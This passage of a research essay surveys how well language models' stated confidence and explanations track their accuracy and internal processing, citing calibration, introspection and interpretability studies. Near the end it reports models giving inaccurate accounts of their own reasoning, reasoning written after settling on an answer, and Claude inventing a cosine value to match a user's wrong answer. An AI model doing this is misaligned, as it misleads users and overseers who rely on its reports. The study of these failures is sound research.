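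The range of difficulty also matters. Suppose 95% of students get the easiest question on a test right and only 20% get the hardest one right, while the students' total scores all fall between 60% and 75%. A student can then sort her answers into likely right and likely wrong fairly well just by noticing which questions are obscure. To rank herself, she would have to detect much smaller differences between people, and she mostly lacks the evidence about her classmates to do so.

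An overall self-estimate also covers more than confidence in a single answer does. In *Self-Monitoring Accuracy over Time for a Complex Diagnostic Skill*, a study of students learning ultrasound, each student answered a single question about confidence on a five-point scale, while examiners scored several skills for a total of up to 50 points. A student who handles the probe well but misreads the image has no obvious way to show this in one rating. The researchers acknowledge that the mismatch between the two measures may have made it harder for students to judge themselves.

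It is therefore unclear whether people judge themselves poorly overall because the judgments are broad or because they involve comparison with other people. Two of the results above suggest that comparison with others matters. Eva and Regehr's participants ranked whole subjects sensibly, and Rouault's could usually tell which of two tasks they were doing better on, even without feedback. Both judgments covered many answers, but people only had to compare their own performance in one area with their own performance in another. A person who is too confident about everything can still do this, because her overconfidence affects both sides of the comparison.

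Fraundorf and colleagues propose asking doctors to rate themselves at three levels: as doctors in general, on a topic such as high blood pressure, and on a particular question about it. Researchers could use the topic and question ratings to check both whether each doctor does better on the ones she rates higher, and whether doctors who rate themselves higher than their colleagues do better than them. If the problem is how broad a rating is, doctors should be much better at ranking questions than topics by how well they do on them. If the problem is comparing themselves with other people, they should rank both fairly well, but even their ratings of single questions should be a poor guide to which doctor knows more.

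## Reasons to expect, or not to expect, the human pattern in machines

Like a person, a language model can give an answer, say how sure it is and explain how it reached the answer. The findings about people suggest an argument about which of these reports to trust:

1. People's confidence in single answers is informative because it draws on the evidence behind the answer.
2. People's explanations fail because they draw on general theories of behaviour.
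3. Language models resemble people in both respects.
4. So a model's confidence should be more reliable than its explanations.

The first two premises hold only within limits. Koriat's students were confidently wrong when the evidence misled them, and Morris's participants could say quite accurately how much the size of a home had mattered to them. A model that closely resembled people would therefore be sure of some wrong answers and explain some of its choices well. The third premise is the most doubtful, because a model could produce the same kinds of reports as a person through a very different process.

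### What people and models have in common

Steyvers and Peters (2025) report in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that people and models both tend to be overconfident on the same tasks, and that their confidence ratings can be about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both can improve with training. Models also translate words such as "likely" into percentages much as people do.

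Steyvers and Peters see a further parallel in how confidence might arise. Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and seeing how often its answers agree. In Koriat's theory, a person similarly feels sure when the considerations she samples from memory agree. But the researcher does the sampling in the model's case, so the parallel doesn't show that a model writes "90%" for a similar reason.

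Steyvers and Peters also describe differences between people and models. Psychologists usually think that a person's confidence depends on a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the thinking that led to her answer. Steyvers and Peters suspect that models may not form one unless prompted. Models are also worse than people at keeping their own beliefs apart from a speaker's. If someone says that a claim is probably true, a model's estimate of the speaker's confidence may depend partly on whether the claim fits what the model has learned.

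### From probabilities to stated confidence

The best reason to expect a model's confidence to be informative is that the model computes probabilities whenever it answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the program picks one. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" 80% and "Sydney" 15%. Steyvers and Peters report that these probabilities consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence the model states.

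Stated confidence is the degree of certainty that a model gives for its answer, in words or numbers. If a user asks how sure it is about Canberra, the model produces "90%" one token at a time, just as it produced "Canberra". This procedure doesn't guarantee that the 90% will match the earlier 80%. The third premise is true only if something inside the model connects the two.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how Gemma 3 27B, a model made by their employer, Google DeepMind, produces confidence ratings. They gave the model a trivia question, its own answer and then a request to rate its confidence. The model processes text from left to right, so its internal activity at the line break just after the answer can't depend on the request. Yet altering that activity changed the rating. In one test, the researchers replaced it with activity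 from another question, on which the model had reported low confidence. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer before it processes the request for a rating.

This supports the third premise, but the evaluation doesn't seem to be simply read off the token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while internal activity after the answer explained 38%. Altering the activity that produced the first word of the answer didn't change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues see this as evidence for a second-order process, which counts against Steyvers and Peters's suspicion. Still, a separate evaluation can rely on poor evidence, such as how familiar the topic is.

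In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a weaker connection in three smaller models. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right. In one model, a pattern of internal activity had a correlation of 0.80 with this success rate, while a different pattern tracked stated confidence. Treated as directions in the space of possible activity, the two patterns had a cosine similarity that stayed below 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains information about its likely accuracy but does not use it to produce its stated confidence.

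Perpendicular directions don't prove this, because activity along them can still rise and fall together. Height and shoe size are separate axes on a graph, but taller people tend to have bigger feet. The result also depended on how the researchers asked. When the model only rated its confidence, another way of measuring the two directions gave a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions were partly opposed.

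Training can change the confidence a model states without changing what it knows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Steyvers and Peters suggest that people dislike answers that express uncertainty, so this training may teach models to avoid expressing it. Miao and Ungar cite studies in which such training raised stated confidence.

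Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, instead trained models to state their confidence more accurately. They measured how well a model's repeated answers to a question agreed, converted that agreement into a confidence rating and trained the model to state the rating. Stated confidence became much more accurate, but the share of right answers hardly changed. Learning to rate single answers didn't reliably help the models choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. If the training had taught them to report one internal signal of certainty, both skills should have improved.

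False feedback also changed the confidence of Van Marcke's participants without changing their accuracy, but a uniform rise in confidence affects only calibration. Models may have a worse problem, because the more their ratings bunch together, the less useful the ratings are for identifying wrong answers. Before the extra training, the two models that Steyvers and colleagues tested rated their confidence in most answers at around 85% to 95%.

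### Explanations learned from human text

Nisbett and Wilson thought people take many of their theories about behaviour from their culture. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including people's accounts of why they did things. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, says this gives them a "playbook" for acting like introspective agents, whether or not they are.

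Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included brainstorming, picturing elephants on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no way to do. Comșa and Shanahan allow that a phrase such as "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might loosely fit some internal activity, but they think the model was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

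This resembles the human failure in the second premise but adds a source of error. A shopper who explains her choice with a theory about shoppers is at least using a theory about people like her. If a model explained that it chose Canberra because it remembered a map in a textbook, it would be giving the student's reason. A theory about people correctly explains a model's answer only where the model works as people do.

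Models may also share some of people's success at explaining their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models random preferences that no general theory would predict, such as a liking for low ceilings, and found that the models could report them moderately well. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-5 was about as good as people at describing how it weighed different factors, although the earlier GPT-4o was not. The third premise may therefore be true of only some models.

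### Repeating questions and altering internal states

Some tests are much easier to run on a model than on a person. The geography student saw only one version of her exam, so nobody could tell whether listing Canberra under B rather than D had affected her. A researcher can give the same model both versions, and it won't remember the first when it sees the second. Suppose it chooses Canberra 90 times out of 100 under B and 70 times out of 100 under D. The letter affects this model's answers, so if its explanations never mention the letter, they leave out a cause. The researcher still can't tell which of the 90 answers depended on the letter, since most would have been the same under D.

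Researchers can also check a model's confidence by repeating a question. A person asked the same question 50 times will remember her earlier answers, but a model can start fresh each time. If it gets 35 right, its success rate is about 70%, give or take 13 points. Researchers can compare this rate with the model's stated confidence on that question, without pooling many different questions. But a model that has learned a common misconception could give the same wrong answer all 50 times, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

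Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity far more precisely than they can alter a person's brain activity, for example with magnetic stimulation. If a report depends on an internal state, changing the state should change the report. However, a model may detect that something is unusual without detecting what has changed. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked four models to distinguish tampering with their internal activity from prompts that pushed them towards a particular concept, and the models often mistook the prompts for tampering.

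A self-report can also be accurate for the wrong reason. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, use "causal bypass" for a self-report based on a signal that is only correlated with the state it describes. For example, a model might rate its confidence by how common the words in a question are. Its ratings would be accurate as long as questions with common words were easy, but misleading for a hard question in plain language. Tang and colleagues found that ordinary training on self-reports led to causal bypass. Training models to report internal values that the researchers had altered made the reports more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of data.

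### When a report counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan propose a deliberately light definition of introspection. A model's report counts if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and that state helped cause the report. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token and that the model can't read directly. They asked Gemini 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which affected the judgment.

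Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could read the sentence and make the same guess. They compare the model to someone who learns she has a fever when an experimenter shows her a thermometer reading taken while she slept. In their view, introspection must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested four other models, which nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence, whatever their temperature was actually set to. Each model was also no better at judging its own temperature than other models were at judging it.

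This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's observer test, with a limit on how much computation the observer can use. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) instead limit what the observer can see. They count a model as having strict privileged access to something only if an observer who sees just the model's input and output text can't reliably infer it. The choice of observer also matters, because one model may predict another's answers badly simply because the two were trained differently, as *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reduces this problem by using a copy of the same model as the observer and showing it only the visible text.

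Lindsey also requires the state to affect the report inside the model, rather than through text the model has already written, which excludes the temperature guess. His last condition is that the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. If researchers stimulate a model until it writes "I am thinking about love", the stimulation may only have made the word "love" more likely, without the model registering anything about its own state. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

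Singh and colleagues set a similar condition and argue that accurate reports alone can't show that a model meets it. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever internal activity passed some threshold, and it might often be right without monitoring anything as its own state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues more optimistically that models process information about their internal states before they answer. Reports of conscious experience can't be checked against known answers, so these results don't validate them.

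Some confidence reports count as introspection under one definition but not another. Suppose that a model answers a question ten times out of the user's sight, finds that eight answers agree and reports 80% confidence. Comșa and Shanahan would count this report as introspection. Song and colleagues would not, because an outsider could ask the question ten times with the same amount of computation. The difference doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know whether to trust the answer, as long as answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. It matters more for explanations, because if an outsider could explain the model's choice just as well from the visible text, the model's own explanation would give us no extra information about how it chose.

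## What language models' stated confidence says about their accuracy

A user who reads "90%" beside a model's answer usually has no other evidence of whether the answer is right. Researchers can also measure the model's confidence by the probability it assigns to its answer and by how often its answers agree when they repeat the question. They can check all three measures against an answer key, as they do with a student's confidence ratings.

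### Three signals and how to obtain them

On a multiple-choice question, researchers use the probability the model gives to the letter it picks. For a longer answer, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but the product depends on the wording. If a model divides its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", each wording gets only part of the total probability for Canberra as the answer.

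Steyvers and colleagues measured agreement by asking a model each question ten times and taking the share of answers that matched the most common one. For short trivia answers, a language model first grouped those with the same meaning. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it takes ten times as much computation.

Researchers can get a model's stated confidence just by asking for it, but how they ask varies a good deal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers show the model a question and its earlier answer, then ask it to pick one of ten labels without any reasoning. The labels run from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

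Suppose a user asks in which year Australia's parliament moved to Canberra. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning and ends with "1927", which is correct. The three signals might look like this:

| Signal | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | "1927", given the reasoning before it | 98% |
| Agreement over ten runs | 1927 six times, 1913 three times, 1901 once | 60% |
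| Stated confidence | "I'm 90% sure" | 90% |

The probability is high because the model's reasoning has already reached 1927, so hardly any other year could follow. It leaves out the chance that the reasoning went wrong, which repeating the question does reflect because each run can reason differently. If the model had answered without reasoning, the first two figures would have been much closer, since the program normally picks answers in proportion to their probabilities.

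One right answer can't show which of the three figures was best calibrated. If the model gets about 60 out of 100 such questions right, the agreement figure was the best calibrated.

### The first studies

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shaped much of this research. They found that the probabilities large models assigned to answers on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated when the questions were suitably formatted. They also had a model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. The model judged its answers better when they first showed it several of its other answers to the same question.

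Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it, a judgment close to Hart's feeling of knowing. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of questions but were less well calibrated on them. In each case, the researchers read a probability from inside the model, so their results are only indirect evidence about the percentages a chatbot writes for its users.

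### Sorting and calibration without extra training

Steyvers and Peters think that studies of models' confidence disagree partly because their methods differ so much. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* avoids this problem by comparing models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on the same 2,487 questions, which are in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Stated confidence was nearly always above 80%, whether the answer was right or wrong, with medians from 90% for Llama 3.1 70B to 100% for GPT-3.5. Token probabilities were also high, but they varied more, and in every model they were above 80% more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

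A language model's stated confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance and still be almost useless. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* reports results for 237 questions and counts a score of 8 or more as high confidence. GPT-4o gave high confidence to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant, but an area under the curve based on these two levels would be only 0.53. GPT-4o's high-confidence answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 70% for all its answers. Gemini 2.0 Pro did about as badly, and for DeepSeek V3 the difference could have been due to chance.

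*GRACE* (2025), which used a quiz tournament as a benchmark, found that people's confidence matched their accuracy better than language models' did. Each question revealed its clues one at a time, and teams buzzed in when they felt sure enough to answer. Even the strongest models were less confident than people when right and more confident when wrong. As more clues appeared, people who knew the answer became more likely to buzz, while models became less likely to.

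Asking for confidence before answers can also change how confident a model is. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) describes a method that first asks a model only how confident it is about each question, then asks for the answers separately. On two tests of academic knowledge, this significantly reduced overconfidence and made confidence vary with difficulty in a more human-like way.

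In their survey of the field, Liu and colleagues cite evidence that long reasoning can raise a model's accuracy while making its confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They describe models' sensitivity, which is how well their confidence makes this separation, as weak to moderate overall.

### Training models to state their confidence

Training can improve these ratings considerably, at least on familiar subjects. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on academic questions, school maths and trivia, then tested it on new questions in those subjects and on three tests it hadn't trained on. To measure calibration, they grouped answers with similar confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its number of answers. This average is called the expected calibration error, and a perfect score is 0. The geography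 student who was overconfident by 7.4 points would have an error of about 0.07.

| Test | Area before | Area after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic questions | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School maths | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
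| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

On the new subjects, the model got somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its calibration improved much less, and on common misconceptions it got worse. The starting point also makes the training look more effective than it was. An initial calibration error of 0.75 in school maths means the model got at most about a quarter of the problems right, so it probably had to answer without writing out its working.

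Before training, the researchers converted the agreement scores into the accuracy that usually went with them. When they skipped this step, the model still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, but its calibration error on academic questions was 0.31 instead of 0.04. The error was larger because the model's repeated answers agreed with each other far more often than they were right.

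The skill carried over less well to a different kind of judgment. Training on single ratings didn't reliably help the models choose between two questions, and training on those choices didn't improve their ratings. Training on both tasks together raised the area to 0.79 on the medical questions and 0.66 on the legal ones, and reduced the calibration error to 0.15 on both. But the other model, Llama 3.1 70B, was slightly worse at comparing questions after the combined training than after training on comparisons alone.

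A newer method also rewards a model for judging how good its confidence ratings are. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes several answers to a question and puts a confidence score on every sentence. The researchers compare each score with how consistently the model makes the same claim when it answers again. If the two are close enough, the score counts as faithful. The model also predicts what share of its scores will be faithful, and the researchers calculate

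Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Suppose half of the scores in an answer are faithful and the model predicted 80%. Then Z is 1 − (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.91. If the answer's scores are more faithful than average, training strengthens the model's tendency to write such answers, and the method multiplies this effect by 1 + Z, which is 1.91 here and would be 2 if the prediction were perfect.

The researchers trained small models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten sets of questions, including maths and science. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is perfect. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84, or to 0.77 when the same training was done without the multiplier. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.54 to 0.83, but fell to 0.51 without the multiplier. Much larger models without this training scored lower, even with a prompt designed to help them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70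 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, though these two expressed their confidence in words instead of numbers.

Z is usually close to 1, so the multiplier nearly doubles the weight on faithfulness whatever the model predicts, and some of the improvement could come from that extra weight. The main target is also for the model's stated confidence to match how consistently it answers, whether or not the answers are true. A model that answered "Sydney" every time someone asked for Australia's capital would count as faithful if it claimed to be 100% sure. The researchers added smaller rewards for accuracy and ordinary calibration to limit this problem.

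### Knowing oneself or knowing what is hard

A model could separate its right answers from its wrong ones without using any information specific to itself. If it can detect that a question is obscure, it can predict that it will get the question wrong, as most models would. The geography teacher can predict many of a student's mistakes in the same way.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tests whether a language model can judge, without attempting a question, whether it in particular can answer it. The paper calls this ability "individuated metacognition". Moran and Whiting gave 20 models, from older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 421 and 1,000 questions from each of six tests. The tests covered factual recall, academic knowledge, law, two levels of maths, and scientific programming.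 Before attempting each question, the model had to say yes or no to whether it could answer it. The factual questions came from a reading test, so the researchers removed the passage containing the answer and asked whether the model could answer without it.

They then compared the models two at a time. Suppose Claude says it can answer a question, Gemini says it can't, and exactly one of them gets it right. If each model's confidence reflected its own knowledge, Claude would usually be the one that was right. If both models were only judging how hard the question was, and Claude was generally more likely to say yes, Claude would be right no more often than their overall accuracy would suggest.

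Moran and Whiting summarised each pair with a correlation called Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. It averaged only 0.037 for factual recall, 0.025 for the harder maths test and 0.072 for the easier one, slightly higher than chance would produce. The researchers also calculated the τ expected if each model predicted its own results as well as it did but shared no sense of difficulty with the others. The observed values were well below this, except on the easier maths test.

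Even a small positive τ doesn't have to reflect self-knowledge. A model that gets everything wrong and says it can't answer anything will look very self-aware when compared with a competent one. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every test except the easier maths one. There it came from pairs in which only one model had training in step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning models had often solved the problem while deciding whether they could solve it. In those cases their confidence is still informative to a user, but it reflects a completed attempt rather than a prediction made beforehand.

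For one or two models on each test, the researchers repeated the yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of "yes" answers as a confidence rating. They compared this rating with the average judgment of all the models, and with a simple statistical program that counted features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as the words "maybe" and "wait". The table gives the area under the curve for each method's predictions of whether the model named in the row would be right.

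| Test | Model | Its own judgments | All models' judgments | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Factual recall | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Academic knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Easier maths | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Harder maths | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
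| Programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

This is a version of the observer test, and the models did badly. The group's opinion predicted a model's results at least as well as the model's own 20 judgments, except on academic knowledge, where the difference was negligible. The group had an advantage because averaging over different models cancels out their individual quirks, while asking one model 20 times doesn't. The program also had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to records of right and wrong answers. Even so, the program's success on law suggests that the model's reasoning contained signs of error that were missing from its yes-or-no judgments.

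The models' shared sense of difficulty isn't very accurate either. On factual recall, the correlation between how hard the models collectively expected a question to be and how hard it turned out to be was 0.59. It fell to 0.23 when limited to questions on which the models differed in both confidence and results. On the harder maths test, the same restriction lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.08. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because leaving out the easiest and hardest questions lowers a correlation even if the models judge the rest equally well.

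The study has other limits. A model would answer "yes" whether it was 51% or 99% sure, so a yes-or-no question can hide differences in confidence. Models with similar accuracy may also have similar training, which would leave fewer differences in knowledge to detect. Some questions may be impossible to answer without the passages the researchers removed. Most importantly, the models gave these judgments before answering. The internal activity that Kumaran and colleagues found after Gemma's answers suggests that a model might still have private information about an answer it has just produced.

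The result matters most to people choosing between models. Software that sends each question to the model with the highest stated confidence relies on that confidence reflecting the model's particular strengths, and Moran and Whiting found no good evidence that it does. Someone with only one model can still use its stated confidence to decide which answers to check first, because low confidence can identify questions that are hard for every model, including that one.

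### Ratings of effort and ability

Asking a model how sure it is may not be the best way to find its mistakes. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then give ratings from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including how confident they were, how much effort the question had taken, how able they were to answer it, and how pleasant it was. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a small version of GPT-5.2.

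Ratings of effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence ratings did. On the harder tasks, using each model's best scale instead of confidence raised the area by about 0.07 for closed models and 0.09 for open ones. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the best of seven noisy scales will usually beat any one of them by chance. But chance wouldn't explain why effort was the best scale most often. Effort ratings were also less overoptimistic than confidence ratings. They were most useful on tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings were better for tasks that relied on recall. Ratings of pleasantness and other feelings added little.

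People also use effort as a cue, as in Koriat's theory, where a choice that takes longer feels less certain. But a model's effort rating may reflect the length of its answer or the apparent difficulty of the question, both of which an observer could judge, rather than how much work the model did. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the ratings come from self-monitoring. Their results are therefore compatible with Moran and Whiting's, since asking about effort could draw out a better estimate of how hard a question is for models in general.

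### Forecasting a total score

A model's forecast of how many questions it will get right is the closest counterpart to a student's estimate of her exam score. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues compared such forecasts with people's. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the tasks included predicting the results of American football games and Academy Awards, and identifying drawings. Both people and models were overconfident beforehand, but only people corrected their estimates afterwards. Someone who had expected to get 18 right and got 15 would typically revise her estimate to about 16.

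The same models were no worse than people at judging single questions, at least on some tasks. Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024) presented early results for the football games on a poster. The gamma correlations between confidence and correctness ranged from 0.05 to 0.24, with no reliable difference between people, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. These correlations are all low, though football results depend a lot on luck. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that such experiments often use fewer than 50 questions. ChatGPT and Bard have also changed greatly since then, so the failure to adjust may not apply to their successors.

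### Forecasting success on programming tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used many more tasks, asking models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming problems before attempting it. They switched off the reasoning models' hidden reasoning to stop them from solving the problems before forecasting, which Moran and Whiting's models had done. Every model's average forecast was higher than its actual success rate. Most models still gave higher forecasts to the problems they went on to solve. Newer and more capable models generally weren't better at telling these problems from the ones they would fail, although successive Claude models did improve.

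Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, and told it the result of every job it accepted. The model could do about half the jobs, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most jobs and roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon accepted only about half, and its profits rose.

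Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become more selective about which jobs it accepted, but no better at telling which ones it could do. Being selective can raise earnings even when a model is only weakly able to tell these jobs apart. Suppose a model can do five jobs out of ten, and earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts all ten, it earns nothing overall. If it accepts only the five it rates most likely to succeed and three of them do, it earns $1. All the models remained overconfident even after repeated failures, but their decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated. This is some evidence that the stated chances reflect whatever guides their choices.

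Language models don't always get better at forecasting their own success as they work through a longer task, even though they get more evidence about how it is going. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 real software problems and asked them after every step how likely they were to succeed. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures at the end than at the start. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better than the others.

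Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three later models on 100 harder software problems. One copy of a model wrote the solution and another estimated the chance of success. The second copy made its estimate before any work began, after reading the finished solution, or after reading it with instructions to look for bugs.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
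|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after reading the solution | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Area, before any work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Area, after reading the solution | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Area, after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Reading the solution seems to have made the estimates slightly less informative, even though it provided more evidence. With only 100 problems, the differences between these areas could be due to chance, and some may be no better than guessing. But the pattern was the same in all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy solution looks convincing and distracts from how hard the problem is. This would also fit with models being less overconfident when researchers ask for confidence separately from the answer.

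The estimates fell during the work, whereas those in Barkan's study rose. After seeing three-quarters of Claude's attempt, the second copy gave an average estimate of only 17%, below the true success rate. It had lost confidence in successful and unsuccessful attempts alike. Barkan's models were judging their own work in progress on easier problems, and either difference could explain why they grew more confident. Neither study covers models released since early 2026, which can solve many more of these problems, so the size of the overconfidence may have changed.

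When GPT-5.2-Codex looked for bugs in a solution, its estimate of the chance that the solution worked fell by about the same amount whether or not it actually worked. A standard statistical correction based on past results was a better way to lower the estimates, and reduced the model's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the original estimates barely separated good solutions from bad ones, so most of the corrected estimates would be close to 35%. A software team could use them to predict how many of the model's solutions would fail, but they would be little help in deciding which ones to check.

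## What language models' explanations say about how they reached an answer

There is no answer key for checking a model's explanation of how it reached an answer, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how a model had worked out a simple sum.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the researchers report that the model had used two paths at once, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. The first gave about 92, and the second drew on a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

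To find these paths, the researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate part of Claude's processing. This network splits internal activity into features, patterns that appear when the model processes something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers calculated how strongly each feature affected the others and worked backwards from the answer.

The imitation might not work the way Claude does, so they also altered the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, Claude answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 should have produced 92, but in that test Claude answered 91.

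Claude's explanation was partly right, since Claude did handle the last digits separately. But the steps the researchers traced didn't include carrying a 1. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but have to learn to do the sums without such help. If so, Claude explained its answer with a general theory of how people add, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their choices with general theories.

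The method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even for short questions, so Claude may have taken other steps that the researchers couldn't see. Interpreting the results for one short prompt also takes them a few hours. The case shows that a model can give a correct answer and a wrong account of how it got there, but not how often this happens.

### Reasoning written before the answer

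Claude explained its sum after answering, so the explanation can't have helped it reach 95. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, can help, because the model processes its own earlier words as it writes the next ones. If it first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it can use that 1 when it adds the tens. The same explanation would then be more likely to be true.

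Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of internal activity in which models settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning. Such reasoning is closer to an explanation given afterwards, even though it appears before the answer.

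A model's written reasoning can also lead to its answer without showing where the answer came from. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude can't easily calculate this cosine. Its internal activity showed it dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. It then presented 0.8 as the cosine, and multiplying that by 5 gave the user's answer. When the researchers changed the user's figure, Claude's calculation changed to match.

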